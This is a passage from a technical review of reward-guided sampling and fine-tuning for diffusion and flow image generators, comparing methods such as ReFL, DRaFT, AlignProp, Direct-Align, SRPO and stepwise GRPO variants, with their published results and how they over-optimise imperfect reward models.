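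Real data usually form separate clusters, or modes. Exact steering can draw a trajectory towards a distant mode if the reward there is high enough, because h_t includes every output that is still possible. One-sample steering follows the reward's slope around samples that mostly belong to the nearest mode, so a distant mode with a much higher reward has almost no influence.

Dandapanthula and Boffi demonstrate this with two equally likely Gaussian modes, one on each side of zero. The reward is −R for negative outputs and 0 for the rest. Exact steering ends on the correct side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows. But the reward's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, so k-sample steering ends on the correct side only 50% of the time for any finite k. This reward is deliberately extreme. When the reward was a smooth bump centred near one mode, one-sample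 steering did send more trajectories to that side.

Best-of-n sampling makes up for the missing information by comparing finished outputs from n different starting points. In the two-mode example, it fails only if all n trajectories end on the wrong side, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n), or 94% for n = 4. In 1,000 trials with n = 4, Dandapanthula and Boffi measured a success rate of 93%.

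However, best-of-n is not designed to sample from the tilted distribution. Its success rate here is the same whether R is large or tiny. If λR = 1, the tilted distribution has 73% of its outputs on the better side, and best-of-4 exceeds that. Choosing n is therefore another way to set how hard to optimise.

A test on a checkerboard pattern shows that steering can also leave the outputs too spread out. The data filled 18 separate squares, and the reward was highest at one point. Many steered trajectories stayed in squares far from that point, so the total variance was 1.93 with one-sample steering and 1.40 with eight samples, compared with 0.46 for the exact tilted distribution.

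### Tests on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi also guided FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using a fast method for drawing posterior samples. Two of their rewards are simple enough for anyone to see what went wrong:

- **Blueness** is the average blue value minus the average red and green values. Undamped guidance turned a portrait of an artist into a flat blue image without the artist or the candles, and washed the orange out of a fox's fur. With damping, the pictures were still very blue, but the artist, the candlelight and the orange fur remained.
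- **Masked brightness** is the average brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the average outside it. Undamped guidance removed the welder that the prompt asked for, because this brightened the circle. Damped guidance kept the welder.

With ImageReward, undamped guidance produced an archaeologist without the requested brush. It also brightened the lamps of a market but left the rest of the scene dull, and replaced a split scene of a miner above and below ground with a single dramatic one. The damped images followed these prompts better.

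This evidence is mostly images, four per condition, with no held-out metric. It is also hard to tell how much the shape of the schedule mattered. Most damped runs used λ = 100 and σ = 0.1. With these values, the strength starts at about 33 and does not reach 50 until t is about 0.09. Guidance was active for only five steps, starting near the noisy end, so damping probably worked much like a lower constant λ.

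The reported numbers come from a prompt for a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, was asked whether the word was clearly visible, and the reward was based on how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The table gives the model's average probability of "yes", estimated from 20 images per method.

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
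|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| One-sample guidance | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Eight-sample guidance | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Damped guidance | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

One-sample guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward hacking, though it isn't over-optimisation in the usual sense because the score fell. Damped guidance scored slightly higher than no guidance, but the difference is within the margin of error. Choosing the best of several finished images helped far more than guidance did.

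### Adversarial gradients

Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can drastically alter a neural reward model's score without changing what a person sees, a problem that a quadratic reward does not have. The gradient of the score can point towards such changes, and guidance then raises the score without improving the image. Shen and colleagues call such gradients "adversarial gradients".

In one run, ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on clean images, steered a generator towards the class "indigo bird". The loss fell low, but the guidance failed to produce the bird. Another test started from random backgrounds and followed classifier gradients for 1,000 steps without a generator. A classifier trained on noisy images produced shapes that resembled the target birds, while ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable.

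Their explanation is that noise smooths the classifier. If a loss between 0 and C, however jagged, is averaged over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the slope of the averaged loss is at most C·√(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8·C/σ, so a tiny change to the image cannot cause a large change in the averaged loss. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this average, but a clean-image classifier used on predictions does not get this smoothing.

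Shen and colleagues imitate the smoothing by applying random shifts, resizing, colour changes and cut-outs to each predicted clean output and averaging the gradients. They argue that adding noise instead would take an impractical number of copies because images have so many dimensions. With ten of these random changes, the gradients of ResNet-50 began to show the colour and shape of the target.

Shen and colleagues then used this method, together with an adaptive step size, to steer an image generator with text prompts. One version of CLIP supplied the gradients and a larger version scored the results, so that images that merely fooled the first model would gain less. The average score was 27.7, against 25.9 for the best earlier method. The two versions of CLIP may share some weaknesses, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the random changes from that of the step size. They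 conclude that adversarial gradients "cannot be fully eliminated without training".

### Correcting the prediction before scoring it

Guidance can also go wrong because the predicted output is unlike real data. *Stein Diffusion Guidance* (Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis, 2026) tests a correction for this on drug-like molecules. The method also pushes samples towards regions where the generator has seen few examples, since these may contain new drugs. Both the generator and the reward model are least reliable there.

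The method handles a batch of 512 to 3,000 samples together. At each step it does the following:

1. It predicts a clean molecule from every intermediate state.
2. It moves each prediction towards molecules that the generator considers likely given the intermediate state, and pushes similar predictions apart.
3. It adds noise to return the corrected predictions to the current noise level.
4. It predicts again and follows the reward gradient from there.

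The reward model was trained on clean molecules to predict a combination of binding strength and ease of synthesis. For the final evaluation, a docking program calculated how well each molecule fit a target protein. A "novel hit" had to fit better than the median known active molecule, differ enough from every training molecule, and pass thresholds for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. The table gives the percentage of novel hits among 3,000 molecules for four proteins.

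| Method | Fa7 | 5ht1b | Jak2 | Parp1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided generator | 0.37 | 4.67 | 1.17 | 1.93 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.73 | 18.67 | 9.20 | 7.02 |
| Uncorrected predictions | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Re-noising only | 0.96 | 21.72 | 8.72 | 7.93 |
| Full correction | 1.16 | 22.69 | 9.17 | 8.78 |

Guidance from uncorrected predictions was worse than no guidance for all four proteins. In these runs, the reward model's scores for predicted molecules were inflated, but few of the molecules were drug-like or easy to make. This is the usual pattern of over-optimisation, and the correction reduced it.

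Raw predictions may not be the only cause of the uncorrected version's poor results. That version apparently also kept the push towards unusual molecules, and the molecule experiments do not include a version that used raw predictions without that push. Re-noising alone achieves most of the improvement, even though it skips the second operation, which is the method's main theoretical contribution. Returning the samples to a state that the generator can handle therefore seems to matter more than the exact direction of the correction.

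Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on images, without the push towards unusual samples. When they steered towards a class label, the correction raised accuracy from 48.2% to 54.0%, but FID, a measure of distance from real images, worsened from 89.5 to 105.4. Both types of measure improved for deblurring and for increasing resolution. The correction increased running time by 85% for molecules and by 36% for images, where the sampler was faster.

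### Searching over predictions

Search methods, which do not need a gradient, create several intermediate states, predict the clean output from each, and score these predictions to choose which states to continue from. Some keep only the few states with the highest scores. Others, known as particle methods, choose at random, so that states with higher scores are more likely to be copied and those with lower scores are more likely to be dropped. Jain and colleagues point out that most of these methods rely on the same one-step predictions as gradient guidance.

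The highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high, even if each score is right on average. Suppose 16 candidates are equally good, and their predicted scores have independent, normally distributed errors. The candidate with the most positive error then has the highest score, which is too high by 1.77 standard deviations of the error on average, although the candidate is no better than the others.

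If the candidates do differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true values and ε that of the errors. Among 16 candidates, the winner's true value is on average 1.77·τ²/√(τ² + ε²) above the mean, and its score overstates that value by an average of 1.77·ε²/√(τ² + ε²). Half of the apparent gain is real when τ and ε are equal, and a tenth is real when ε is three times τ. At high noise levels the predictions are poor, so early selection can discard good candidates for little benefit.

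Random errors mainly waste computation and reduce variety. Systematic errors do more harm, because selection favours whatever feature causes them. In the toy case with reward 1 − x², choosing the highest of 16 predicted scores at t = 0.5 usually picks a state near 0, where the outcome is most uncertain. That state's predicted score is close to 1, but its finished output scores 0.

Search has one advantage over gradients. It chooses only among states that the generator produced by itself, so it cannot add a fine adversarial pattern that the generator would never make. Choosing one of 16 candidates changes the distribution by at most 1.84 nats of KL divergence, but each further round of selection can add as much again.

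Scoring only finished images removes the prediction error. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes the simplest version, best-of-n over random starting noises. Every candidate requires a full sampling run, and the reward model can still be wrong. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that the images found by search could serve as adversarial examples against the reward model, and suggests using them to train a better one.

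The choice of reward model therefore matters for search as well. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) studied a generator that predicts image tokens instead of removing noise. In discussing "verifier hacking", the paper reports that searching for a high aesthetic score can lose details of the prompt, while searching for a high CLIP score can lower visual quality. For prompts with several objects and attributes, ImageReward and a vision-language model gave the best results and the least hacking.

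Jain and colleagues try to combine the accuracy of finished images with the efficiency of early selection. Their method, Diffusion Tree Sampling, stores intermediate states as branches of a tree. It follows a promising branch, adds a new state, runs the generator to the end and scores the finished image. It then uses that score to update the estimated value of every earlier state on the path:

V(parent) = (1/λ)·log(average of exp(λ·V(child)))

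If one lucky result makes a state look good, the method visits that state more often, and the new results correct the estimate. With unlimited runs, the method samples exactly from the reward-tilted distribution. Its greedy version matched the image rewards of best-of-n with up to five times less computation.

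## Fine-tuning by gradients through the prediction

Guidance doesn't change the generator's weights, so it must be repeated for every image. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of gradient to train the generator. The trainer scores an image, computes how each weight affects the score, and adjusts the weights so that later samples score higher without guidance. Unlike GRPO, this requires a reward with a usable gradient, but it can be much faster. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) maximised an aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than an earlier reinforcement learning method did.

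### ReFL

Xu and colleagues introduced reward feedback learning (ReFL) together with ImageReward. With a 40-step sampler, one update works as follows:

1. The trainer picks a random stopping point among the last ten steps.
2. The generator runs from pure noise to that point without storing anything for gradients.
3. The network runs once more, this time with gradients on, and its output gives a predicted clean image.
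4. ImageReward scores the prediction, and backpropagation carries the gradient through that single network call to the weights.

The window is late because the one-step scores described earlier were informative mainly after step 30. That boundary is only a rule of thumb, because the published plot behind it shows one prompt with several random seeds.

Xu and colleagues chose the stopping point at random because training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. They also alternated reward updates with ordinary denoising training on 625,000 images to prevent rapid overfitting. On 466 prompts from real users, annotators preferred the fine-tuned model to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons.

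### Differentiating through the sampler

DRaFT, Clark and colleagues' method, scores only the finished image, so it has no prediction error, but the gradient has to pass back through the sampling steps. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that doing this naively for Stable Diffusion would take about a terabyte of memory. Both groups avoided this by training small add-on matrices (LoRA) instead of the full weights, and by recomputing intermediate values when the backward pass needs them.

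Differentiating through the whole chain worked poorly even when it fitted in memory. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew rapidly with the number of steps, and that training was most compute-efficient when they differentiated through the last step only. When Prabhudesai and colleagues differentiated through all the steps, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs. Their method, AlignProp, therefore differentiates through a random number of steps between 0 and 50. Raters preferred its images to ReFL's for quality in 71.2% of comparisons and for matching the prompt in 65.0%.

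The papers disagree about training on the last step alone. Clark and colleagues recommend it, Xu and colleagues found it unstable, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that it produced a lower reward than training on a random number of steps (2.91 against 3.30 after 100 epochs). Part of the disagreement comes from whether a comparison gives each method the same number of epochs or the same computing time. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave every method two hours on four GPUs. In that time, AlignProp, whose updates are slow, reached 34.0 on HPS v2.1, a later version of HPSv2, while a last-step version of DRaFT reached 39.0. This does not explain the instability that Xu and colleagues saw.

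Scoring finished images does not prevent over-optimisation. In Clark and colleagues' runs, the images improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring pictures. Shrinking the add-on weights after training reduced this collapse more than a KL penalty or early stopping did. *DiT-Air* (2025), which used a similar method, reports that HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images. Its remedy was to stop training early.

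### One network as generator and forecaster

During guidance, the prediction network stays fixed, so an optimiser can only search for states whose predictions score well. Fine-tuning through a prediction can change the predictions themselves. The same network output determines both the sampler's next step and the predicted final image that the reward model scores.

Its forecasts are accurate because regression training, as *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains, teaches it the average that Tweedie's formula needs. The reward gradient is a different training signal:

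∇_θ r(x̂_0) = (∂x̂_0/∂θ)ᵀ·∇r(x̂_0)

Here θ denotes the weights and x̂_0 the prediction. The expression does not compare x̂_0 with the image the generator eventually produces. After enough of this training, x_t − t·v is still easy to compute, but it is not necessarily an average of possible clean images.

In the toy case with reward 1 − x², training can raise the predicted score without changing the final output. At t = 0.5 and x_t = 1, the correct prediction is 0.96, which scores 0.07. Suppose training changes the network only at this noise level, so that it predicts 0, which scores 1. If the sampler then steps to t = 0.4, it moves to 0.8 instead of 0.99. From there the unchanged network predicts 0.995, and the output still ends at +1, with a score of 0.

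The risk depends on how much of a prediction the sampler uses. A step from t to s moves the sample a fraction 1 − s/t of the way to the prediction. With 40 equal steps, that is 2.5% at the first step, 10% at the tenth step from the end, and 100% at the last, where the prediction is the output. The reward model scores the whole prediction, whichever step it comes from. ReFL's late window therefore limits this risk as well as the blur, although the percentages differ somewhat for its older diffusion model.

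A real network uses the same weights at every step, so a change at one noise level usually spreads to others. If the toy network learned to predict 0 everywhere, the finished output would be 0 and would score 1. The prediction would then be correct, and the remaining problem would be that the reward is high for an output unlike any real one. One could separately measure how far a large generator's predictions drift from its finished images by comparing the two before and after training.

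Continuing the original regression training should help. Xu and colleagues added their denoising loss to prevent overfitting, but it also pulls predictions back towards a true average. However, that average is over the training images, and the fine-tuned generator no longer produces quite the same images.

*Adjoint Matching* (2024) changes the training objective so that the generator should learn to sample from the reward-tilted distribution. During training it uses a "memoryless" sampler, which adds so much noise that the finished output does not depend on the starting noise. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes this independence as sufficient for reaching the tilted distribution. At the exact optimum, the intermediate states are still noisy versions of the finished outputs, so Tweedie's formula holds again, with the tilted distribution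 in place of the original. Real training only approximates this optimum, and according to the 2026 paper, the very strong early noise can weaken the reward signal.

### What late steps can change

Training only the late steps keeps the predictions accurate, but most of the image is already fixed by then. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off their fine-tuned weights for ten steps at a time and found that early steps mainly affected the picture's content, while late steps mainly affected fine detail.

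Wu and colleagues tested this with a reward that depends on layout. It measures the difference between an image and its mirror image, divided by the spread of the pixel values, so a perfectly symmetrical image gets 0. After equal computation, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp all ended between 0.725 and 0.784, while Wu and colleagues' own method, DRTune, reached 0.055.

DRTune trains five steps spread evenly over the 50-step run. Each sampling step adds a multiple of the network's output to a multiple of the current state. DRTune blocks the gradient from passing through the network's input, so on the way back to an early step the gradient is only multiplied by known constants and cannot explode. Blocking this path also leaves out how an early change alters the network's later outputs. This approximation evidently does little harm, since DRTune also had the best result on the other six rewards in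 the comparison.

An optimiser that can change little besides colour and texture has to raise the score through the reward model's biases towards particular colours and textures. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) list some of these biases in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*: HPSv2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed areas. Such models also tend to give higher scores to smooth images with little detail.

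They tested the link to late steps by training FLUX.1-dev with PickScore on the noisiest quarter of the noise levels, the least noisy quarter (the late steps), or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three results and marked the worst one if it looked too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. The annotators marked the model trained on late steps much more often, and the one trained on all steps fairly often. All three runs recovered clean images by the same accurate method, described below, so blurred predictions cannot explain the difference.

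In *Flash-DMD*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) blame the same restriction for the overexposed, oil-painting look of some earlier four-step generators. Training only on noisy steps gave them a higher ImageReward score than training on all steps, although the all-steps version matched the prompts slightly better, as measured by CLIP.

Late-step training can change more than texture. Clark and colleagues found that training on the last step alone altered the whole sampling run, because the early steps use the same weights. When they applied the fine-tuned weights only near the end of sampling, much of the effect disappeared. The changes to the early steps are side effects, however, because the gradient contains no information about how those changes affect the layout.

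Texture artefacts can also come from the reward itself. Clark and colleagues trained a generator to make pictures of bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The animals kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures, which the researchers attribute to the classifier's reliance on texture.

### Recovering the image with recorded noise

Shen, Li and colleagues' method, Direct-Align, makes early steps trainable by starting from a finished image. The generator first produces a clean image x_0 without gradients. The trainer then draws noise ε, keeps a record of it, and builds the intermediate state x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε. Anyone who knows ε can recover x_0 exactly by subtraction, but that would leave the network nothing to learn. Direct-Align therefore uses the network's own noise estimate, ε_θ, for a small share Δ of the noise and the record for the rest:

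x̂_0 = (x_t − Δ·ε_θ − (t − Δ)·ε)/(1 − t)

Substituting the formula for x_t gives

x̂_0 = x_0 + (Δ/(1 − t))·(ε − ε_θ)

The reward model thus receives the real image plus a small multiple of the network's error. At t = 0.95, an ordinary one-step prediction multiplies this error by 0.95/0.05 = 19. With Δ = 0.025, the multiple is 0.5, and a smaller Δ gives a cleaner image. In the published examples, the coarse structure is visible at 95% noise, and at 75% noise the recovered image is almost identical to the original.

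DRaFT had already used part of this idea. One of its variants adds a little noise to the finished image several times and averages the gradients, but only at the noise level of the last step and with an ordinary prediction.

With recorded noise, the score concerns a state built from a real output, not one that the sampler has reached on its way to an unknown output. The trainer already has the finished image, so the optimiser cannot exploit a state that merely looks promising. For the same reason, the score does not estimate the state's value. Many other images are compatible with x_t, but the score shows only whether a small change in the network's output would make this particular image score better.

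For a perfect generator that samples with fresh noise, x_0 is a sample from the posterior given x_t. Averaged over many such pairs, a small update therefore follows the average of the reward's gradients at sharp images, whereas a one-step prediction gives the gradient at the blurred average of those images. These two directions are the same if the reward is quadratic, so recorded noise has no benefit on average. The benefit should be largest for neural reward models, whose gradients may be uninformative on a blurred image.

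The method can't guide a generator during sampling because it needs the finished image in advance. The states it trains on can also differ from those the sampler reaches, particularly with classifier-free guidance. It also doesn't correct the reward model, which can give higher scores to glossy pictures even when the trainer recovers them accurately.

### Results with recorded noise

Shen, Li and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS v2.1 with several methods and asked trained annotators, five per prompt, to rate images for 500 prompts. The last two columns give the percentage of images that the annotators rated "excellent".

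| Method | HPS v2.1 (reward) | PickScore | GenEval | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.289 | 22.67 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT, last step | 0.296 | 22.93 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

Direct-Align and ReFL are the most comparable methods, since both used the same reward and 16 GPU hours. Direct-Align did better on both held-out metrics and slightly better with the annotators. But even though it recovers the image accurately, the annotators still rated its images below those of the model before fine-tuning.

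The large gain came from SRPO, which combines Direct-Align with a different reward. HPS v2.1 compares a vector for the image with a vector for the prompt. SRPO computes this score twice, once with a wanted description such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. Subtracting the scores largely cancels out a preference for red tones that applies regardless of the prompt. The original HPS v2.1 score did not rise, while the share of images rated excellent overall rose more than fivefold. Part of this result was expected, because the reward favoured realism and the annotators judged realism.

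*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* introduces D²-Align, which also combines recorded noise with a corrected reward. The main text gives the ordinary one-step prediction formula, but the algorithms in the appendix take one network step and then remove the remaining noise using the recorded noise. D²-Align corrects the reward by learning a direction in which to shift the prompt's vector, rather than using words chosen by hand. The generator stays frozen for 3,000 steps while the shift is trained to maximise the score of its images. The generator then trains against the shifted reward for 20 steps. The shift probably works partly by keeping the generator close to the original model, because it favours features that the original model's images already have.

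The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2.1 as the reward. Style coverage measures how much of the variety in a collection of real paintings the generator reproduces, and tonal variety measures the spread of brightness, contrast and saturation.

| Method | HPS v2.1 (reward) | ImageReward | GenEval | Style coverage | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.310 | 1.670 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
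| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 1.703 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.296 | 1.533 | 0.623 | 0.234 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 1.771 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest reward but lost most of its stylistic variety, even though it scores finished images. D²-Align kept or improved the variety, but still followed GenEval's instructions less well than the original model. In a blind study with 100 prompts, 20 people chose the best image from five models, including the original. They picked D²-Align's image 48.2% of the time overall and 61.7% for detail.

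SRPO and D²-Align both use recorded noise, so the differences between them must come from something else, most likely the reward. D²-Align's tests support this explanation, since the method did worse on every metric in the comparison without the learned shift.

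## Reinforcement learning with a reward at every denoising step

Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO needs no gradient from the reward model, but it gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage. Several groups have since tried to give each step its own reward, which most compute from a predicted or completed image.

Savani and colleagues object that sharing one advantage across all steps of a trajectory reinforces early mistakes that later steps repair. They show two trajectories for one prompt that both end with a score of about 0.90. The predicted score of one dips at t = 0.86 and recovers, while the other's drops sharply at t = 0.71. Flow-GRPO reinforces the steps that cause these drops as much as the good ones.

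The shared advantage is noisy but not systematically wrong. If later steps often fail to repair an early mistake, the images that follow from it score lower on average, so training discourages it. A mistake that later steps always repair does no harm to the finished image. The shared advantage therefore moves training in roughly the right direction given enough samples, but it may need many. For example, if each of ten steps changes the score by an independent random amount of the same typical size, each step accounts for only a tenth of the variance in the score used to judge it.

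### Rewarding the gain

Savani and colleagues' method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, judges each step by how much it changes the predicted score:

1. **Sample.** The generator produces a group of trajectories for one prompt, all from the same starting noise, with fresh noise at each step.
2. **Score.** From every intermediate state, a deterministic sampler runs to t = 0 in five substeps, and the reward model scores the result. This score is r_t.
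3. **Subtract.** The gain of the step from t to t − 1 is r_{t−1} − r_t.
4. **Normalise.** The trainer subtracts the mean of all gains in the group, across all steps and trajectories, and divides by their standard deviation.
5. **Update.** GRPO proceeds as usual, except that each step has its own advantage.

With one substep instead of five, r_t would be the score of the ordinary one-step prediction.

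Savani and colleagues do not reward r_t itself, to avoid favouring high-scoring predictions over high-scoring finished images. Their published tests do not include a run that rewards r_t directly. A gain still includes the score after the step, so an inflated prediction can earn a reward.

The gains along a trajectory add up to r_0 − r_T, the final score minus the score predicted from pure noise. All trajectories in a group start from the same noise, so r_T is the same for all of them, and ranking them by total gain gives the same order as ranking them by final score. The method changes only how the total is divided among the steps.

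Suppose two three-step trajectories both start with a predicted score of 0.5 and end at 0.8. Flow-GRPO gives every step an advantage of 0, because the final scores are equal. The table compares joint normalisation, which Savani and colleagues use, with separate normalisation at each step.

| Trajectory and step | Score after step | Gain | Advantage, joint | Advantage, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
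| A, first | 0.40 | −0.10 | −1.59 | −1 |
| A, second | 0.70 | +0.30 | +1.59 | +1 |
| A, third | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0 | +1 |
| B, first | 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.79 | +1 |
| B, second | 0.75 | +0.05 | −0.40 | −1 |
| B, third | 0.80 | +0.05 | −0.40 | −1 |

Both versions penalise A's bad first step. Per-step normalisation gives the third steps advantages of +1 and −1, although their gains differ by only 0.05. Joint normalisation keeps small differences small but gives a negative advantage to steps that improved the score by less than the average. In Savani and colleagues' tests, joint normalisation learned faster, and both versions eventually reached similar rewards.

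They chose joint normalisation to preserve the larger gains of the early steps, which settle the composition. Coarse patterns in natural images carry more energy than fine ones, while noise is equally strong at every scale. At spatial frequency k, the signal-to-noise ratio is

((1 − t)/t)² / |k|^α

with α positive, so the layout emerges from the noise before the texture does. On 256 prompts, the average size of a gain, ignoring its sign, was indeed largest in the early steps. Early predictions are also the least accurate, however, and random errors increase this average even when a step has no real effect.

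Savani and colleagues also cite a guarantee that maximising each gain separately comes close to the best overall result. The guarantee holds only if rewards never fall along the way and gains diminish in a particular sense. They did not verify these conditions, and the dips in reward in their example violate the first.

### Faster learning

Savani and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten sampling steps and tested four combinations of reward and prompts. Their method gained more reward per update than Flow-GRPO in all four and ended with clearly higher reward in three. They report that each update took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long, although their timings for ImageReward imply 3.8 times. They also report that training took 20% to 40% less time overall.

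GenEval is a held-out metric for the models trained on PickScore. With classifier-free guidance, the stepwise method scored 0.71, Flow-GRPO 0.68 and the original model 0.63. Most of the advantage over Flow-GRPO came from counting (0.70 against 0.64) and position (0.29 against 0.24). Without classifier-free guidance, both methods scored 0.60. The stepwise method learned faster without losing accuracy on GenEval, but these tests include no separate measure of image quality such as DeQA.

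The stepwise method also seemed more stable than Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO diverged when the reward was UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and again after about 500 updates on a task that combined text rendering with PickScore. The stepwise method kept improving in both cases. Liu and colleagues trained Flow-GRPO on text rendering alone and reached 92% accuracy, so the divergence probably depends on the settings.

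A longer run used GenEval itself as the reward. After 400 GPU hours, the stepwise method scored 0.87, against 0.72 for Flow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues took the 0.72 from the Flow-GRPO paper instead of running the comparison. Liu and colleagues report a final Flow-GRPO score of 0.95, with training curves that extend to about 4,000 GPU hours, so 0.72 cannot be its final result. If the GPU hours in the two papers are comparable, the result shows that the stepwise method learns faster early in training, but not that it reaches a higher final score.

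The paper is also inconsistent about how accurate the predictions need to be. In the main text, one to three substeps gave noisy scores and weakened training, while six to ten added little over five. In the appendix, however, runs with two, five and eight substeps performed about equally well per update and per GPU hour. Savani and colleagues also tried a running-average baseline and a discounted sum of later gains, but neither helped significantly.

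### Completing the image before scoring it

Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DenseGRPO*, tested the quality of predictions more directly. They also reward gains, but they complete each intermediate state with n deterministic steps and normalise the gains separately at each step. With PickScore as the reward, they compared three values of n:

| Completion | GPU hours per 20 updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
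| One step | 11 | Worse than Flow-GRPO |
| Two steps | 13 | Better than one step |
| All remaining steps | 19 | Best |

Full completion takes about 70% more compute than a one-step prediction, but it gave the best results for the same training time. Deng and colleagues argue that this is because reward models are meant for well-denoised images, and one-step predictions are too far from these.

Deng and colleagues measured PickScore on finished images in this test, the same score that Flow-GRPO optimises. The one-step version therefore raised even its own reward less than Flow-GRPO did. It may have raised the scores of predictions without improving the finished images, as Savani and colleagues warn. Inaccurate gains could also have slowed learning. A plot of predicted and final scores over training would help distinguish these explanations, but Deng and colleagues do not report one.

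They also tried rewarding the completed image's score directly, without subtracting the score before the step. This version also beat Flow-GRPO, which is evidence that rewarding scores directly does not always fail. The warning against doing so concerns predictions that average over many possible images, whereas a full completion is an image the generator can produce. The random sampler used in training may still continue differently, but averaging alone cannot produce a high completed score.

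The two papers also describe the scores differently. In Deng and colleagues' plots, completed scores stay close to the final score, and the trajectories keep the same ranking throughout. Savani and colleagues describe curves that frequently cross, possibly because their trajectories share the same starting noise and so diverge only during sampling. Images that start from different noise may already differ in quality by more than the random steps can offset.

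The gains also revealed a problem with Flow-GRPO's sampler. With its standard noise setting, every plotted trajectory lost score at one late step. Normalisation subtracts the average, so training would still reinforce the smallest loss as if it were a success. Deng and colleagues therefore adjust the noise separately for each step, raising it while gains and losses are about equally common and lowering it otherwise. This improved the results further, but their method beat Flow-GRPO even with the standard noise.

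### Higher rewards and lower image quality

The next table shows Deng and colleagues' main results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained a separate model for each of the three rewards. DeQA and ImageReward are held-out metrics.

| Reward | Method | Reward score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | DenseGRPO | 0.97 | 3.83 | 1.02 |
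| Text accuracy | Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| Text accuracy | DenseGRPO | 0.95 | 4.02 | 0.91 |
| PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
| PickScore | DenseGRPO | 24.64 | 4.06 | 1.41 |

DenseGRPO reached a higher reward but a lower DeQA score than Flow-GRPO in every case. The original model scored 4.07 on DeQA, so image quality fell below the original's in the GenEval run, while in the PickScore run only the improvement from Flow-GRPO was lost. Other metrics improved in the PickScore run, including ImageReward and an aesthetic score.

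Deng and colleagues suggest that a more precise signal makes the reward model easier to overfit. The loss of quality could also come from more optimisation in general, since DenseGRPO ended slightly further from the original model in KL divergence than Flow-GRPO. Deng and colleagues attribute this extra distance to their noise schedule. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show whether rewarding each step reduces quality by itself.

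### Turning points

Rewarding a step only for its gain gives it no credit for later improvements that it makes possible. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects*, add this credit at selected steps. Their method, TurningPoint-GRPO, fully denoises every intermediate state and normally rewards each step with its gain. The exceptions are turning points, where the change in score reverses direction to match the overall trend of the trajectory. The reward for a turning point is the final score minus the score before the step.

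Suppose the completed scores along a trajectory are 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.80. The first step lowers the score and the second raises it, in line with the overall upward trend, so the second step is a turning point. It receives a reward of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 instead of its gain of 0.05. The same rule gives a negative reward to steps that begin a lasting decline. A stricter version counts only turning points where the later changes continue in the same direction overall, which guarantees that the replacement reward is larger in magnitude than the gain.

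Since the final score is the starting score plus all the gains, the methods differ in which gains they credit to a step:

| Reward for a step | Earlier gains | Its own gain | Later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score (Flow-GRPO) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completed score after the step | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gain | No | Yes | No |
| Turning-point reward | No | Yes | Yes |

The deterministic completion is a single image, and its score can differ from the average score of the possible random continuations, as in the earlier toy case with a linear reward. Tong and colleagues nevertheless describe it as an average over those continuations.

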